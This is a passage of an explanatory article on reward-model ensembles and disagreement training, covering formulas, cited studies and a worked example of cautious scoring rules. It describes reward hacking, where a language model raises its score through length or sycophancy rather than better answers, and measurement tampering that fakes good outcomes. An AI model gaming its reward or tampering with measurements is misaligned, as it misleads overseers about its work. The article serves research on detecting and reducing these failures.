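One baseline trained only on trusted examples, and the other predicted whether all the measurements would look good. The best-performing probe learned to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another. ACE did not use this information, and Daniels and colleagues suggest that the method could be useful if a system never produced such contradictions.

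ACE's bound happened to suit the data, because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake good outcomes. A developer would not normally know how common tampering was. The scores also depend on details of training. The same probe had reached only 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark, and Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two papers.

CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B have about 350 million and one billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models have. The experiment shows that disagreement training on language models can separate a real outcome from its measurements in prepared text. It doesn't show that the method would detect tampering by a current model acting on its own. A larger model might represent the real outcome more clearly, making it easier for a head to learn. But it might also represent more of the irrelevant differences between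 trusted and untrusted examples, and the heads could disagree about those instead.

### Reward models and their disagreements

Developers often train a language model to raise the scores that a reward model gives its answers. The reward model itself learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, giving the preferred one a higher score. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the usual model of the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

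$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\right)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. *Reward hacking* occurs when the language model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list answer length and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the spurious features that reward models exploit. If people usually prefer the longer answer because it is more complete, a reward model may learn to reward length.

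In most research on reward-model ensembles, the members are trained separately and their disagreement is measured afterwards. In Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), the members differ only because each starts with a different random final layer and trains on a different random half of the comparisons. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) describes ten independently trained reward models that gave noticeably different scores to the same answer to a harmless question about Superman.

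Two reward models can score answers differently and still predict the same preference, as when one gives two answers scores of 3 and 1 and the other gives them 103 and 101. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a training term that keeps the average score of each pair of answers close to zero. Developers can also compare the gap between two answers' scores, which removes any constant added to both.

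### Using disagreement as a warning

A developer can use measured disagreement to make training more cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers several ways of doing so:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the possible scores for an answer, and β weights the penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it gives approximately the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

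Suppose three reward models all give answer A a score of 5 but give answer B scores of 9, 8 and 1.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 |
| Full formula, β = 2 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 1 |

Only the mean favours B. The other rules treat the score of 1 as a sign that the two high scores may be mistaken.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents after discounting uncertain rewards in small decision-making and simulated control tasks, which did not involve language models.

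*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that another form of caution, keeping a language model closer to its starting point in an initial stage of training, can increase reward hacking later.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Measured disagreement can't reveal an error that all the reward models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J models whose individual errors are independent and equally variable,

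$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean score}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{Expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The second formula, which gives expected disagreement, does not include the shared error. With four models and Var(u) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.75 whether Var(c) is 0 or 4, but the error variance of the mean score rises from 0.25 to 4.25. Adding models reduces only the part of this variance that comes from individual errors. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't identify the shared error, because a high score from every model could equally reflect a shared error or a good answer.

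Shared errors matter more when a system searches for high scores. If a language model writes K answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean score's error. With 16 answers, the limit is 1.2 in the example without shared error and 4.9 in the example with it.

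Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training began, but a language model could still exploit failures that all the members shared. Gleave and Irving found that labelling the examples on which their ensemble disagreed most worked no better than labelling random examples, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

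The main reason to consider training reward models to disagree is that it can expose errors they share. If every model rewards length, they may all overrate the same long, poor answer. If disagreement training makes one of them reward accuracy instead, its score for that answer will differ from the others, which makes the error detectable.

### Reward models trained to differ

There is much less research on reward models that training deliberately makes different, and the examples below use other signals than disagreement on unlabelled answers. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) comes closest. Each member adds a small trainable update, called a LoRA, to the same language model. Because members trained this way turned out too similar to measure uncertainty well, the method places their updates in one matrix A and rewards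 a high value of

$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The ratio is the sum of the matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members whose updates are each a single row of numbers, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles and equal in magnitude.

This rewards different weights, not different predictions. Two reward models could have very different updates and still both prefer longer answers.

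*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead bases the disagreement between models on disagreement between people. It fits eight reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The models had distinct preferences, and most of the benefit came from the first six. Their disagreement represents real differences of opinion, so a developer would not want to keep only one model.

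### Disagreement objectives in language models

No published work appears to have tested D-BAT, DivDis or ACE on reward models that are then used to train a language model. The measurement tampering test is the closest application, and the MultiNLI experiments used BERT, an older and smaller language model. Hypothesis reweighting has worked with reward models, but it does not train its heads to disagree.

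Recent work on language models uses disagreement for other purposes. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), one model writes questions and is rewarded when several other models give different answers. This trains the question-writer to find disputed questions, but doesn't train the answering models to learn different rules. The disagreement reward rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches, in an experiment that covered only one round of training.

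*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) does the opposite of disagreement training. It asks a model the same unlabelled question in several wordings and trains it to give the majority answer to all of them. This should help when the wording causes the mistakes. If the model relies on a spurious feature present in every wording, the majority answer will be wrong and training will reinforce it.

DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), uses unlabelled data to avoid a spurious reward without training hypotheses to disagree. It trains a reward model whose features are similar for labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In one test, the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of one kind and one of another. If the four are always fruits in the source data, "pick the one that isn't a fruit" fits every label. But if the target data has four vegetables and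 a dessert, all five fit that rule, so it can't identify the odd one out. Reward models trained only on source data often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, while DIAL learned the intended rule. The test was small, with 100 examples and three seeds, but it suggests that methods other than disagreement can work even when a spurious feature is completely correlated with the label in the source data.

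A developer could test disagreement training directly by training two reward models on comparisons in which the better answer is always the longer one. The developer would also apply ACE's loss to the models' predicted preferences on unlabelled pairs, including some in which the better answer is shorter. A few human comparisons could then show which model had learned to reward quality.

Real training would be harder because the language model's answers change as it learns. If the model starts writing longer but worse answers, length and quality will conflict more often than in the original unlabelled pairs. A developer might therefore have to collect new answers, reconsider the bound and retrain the reward models several times.
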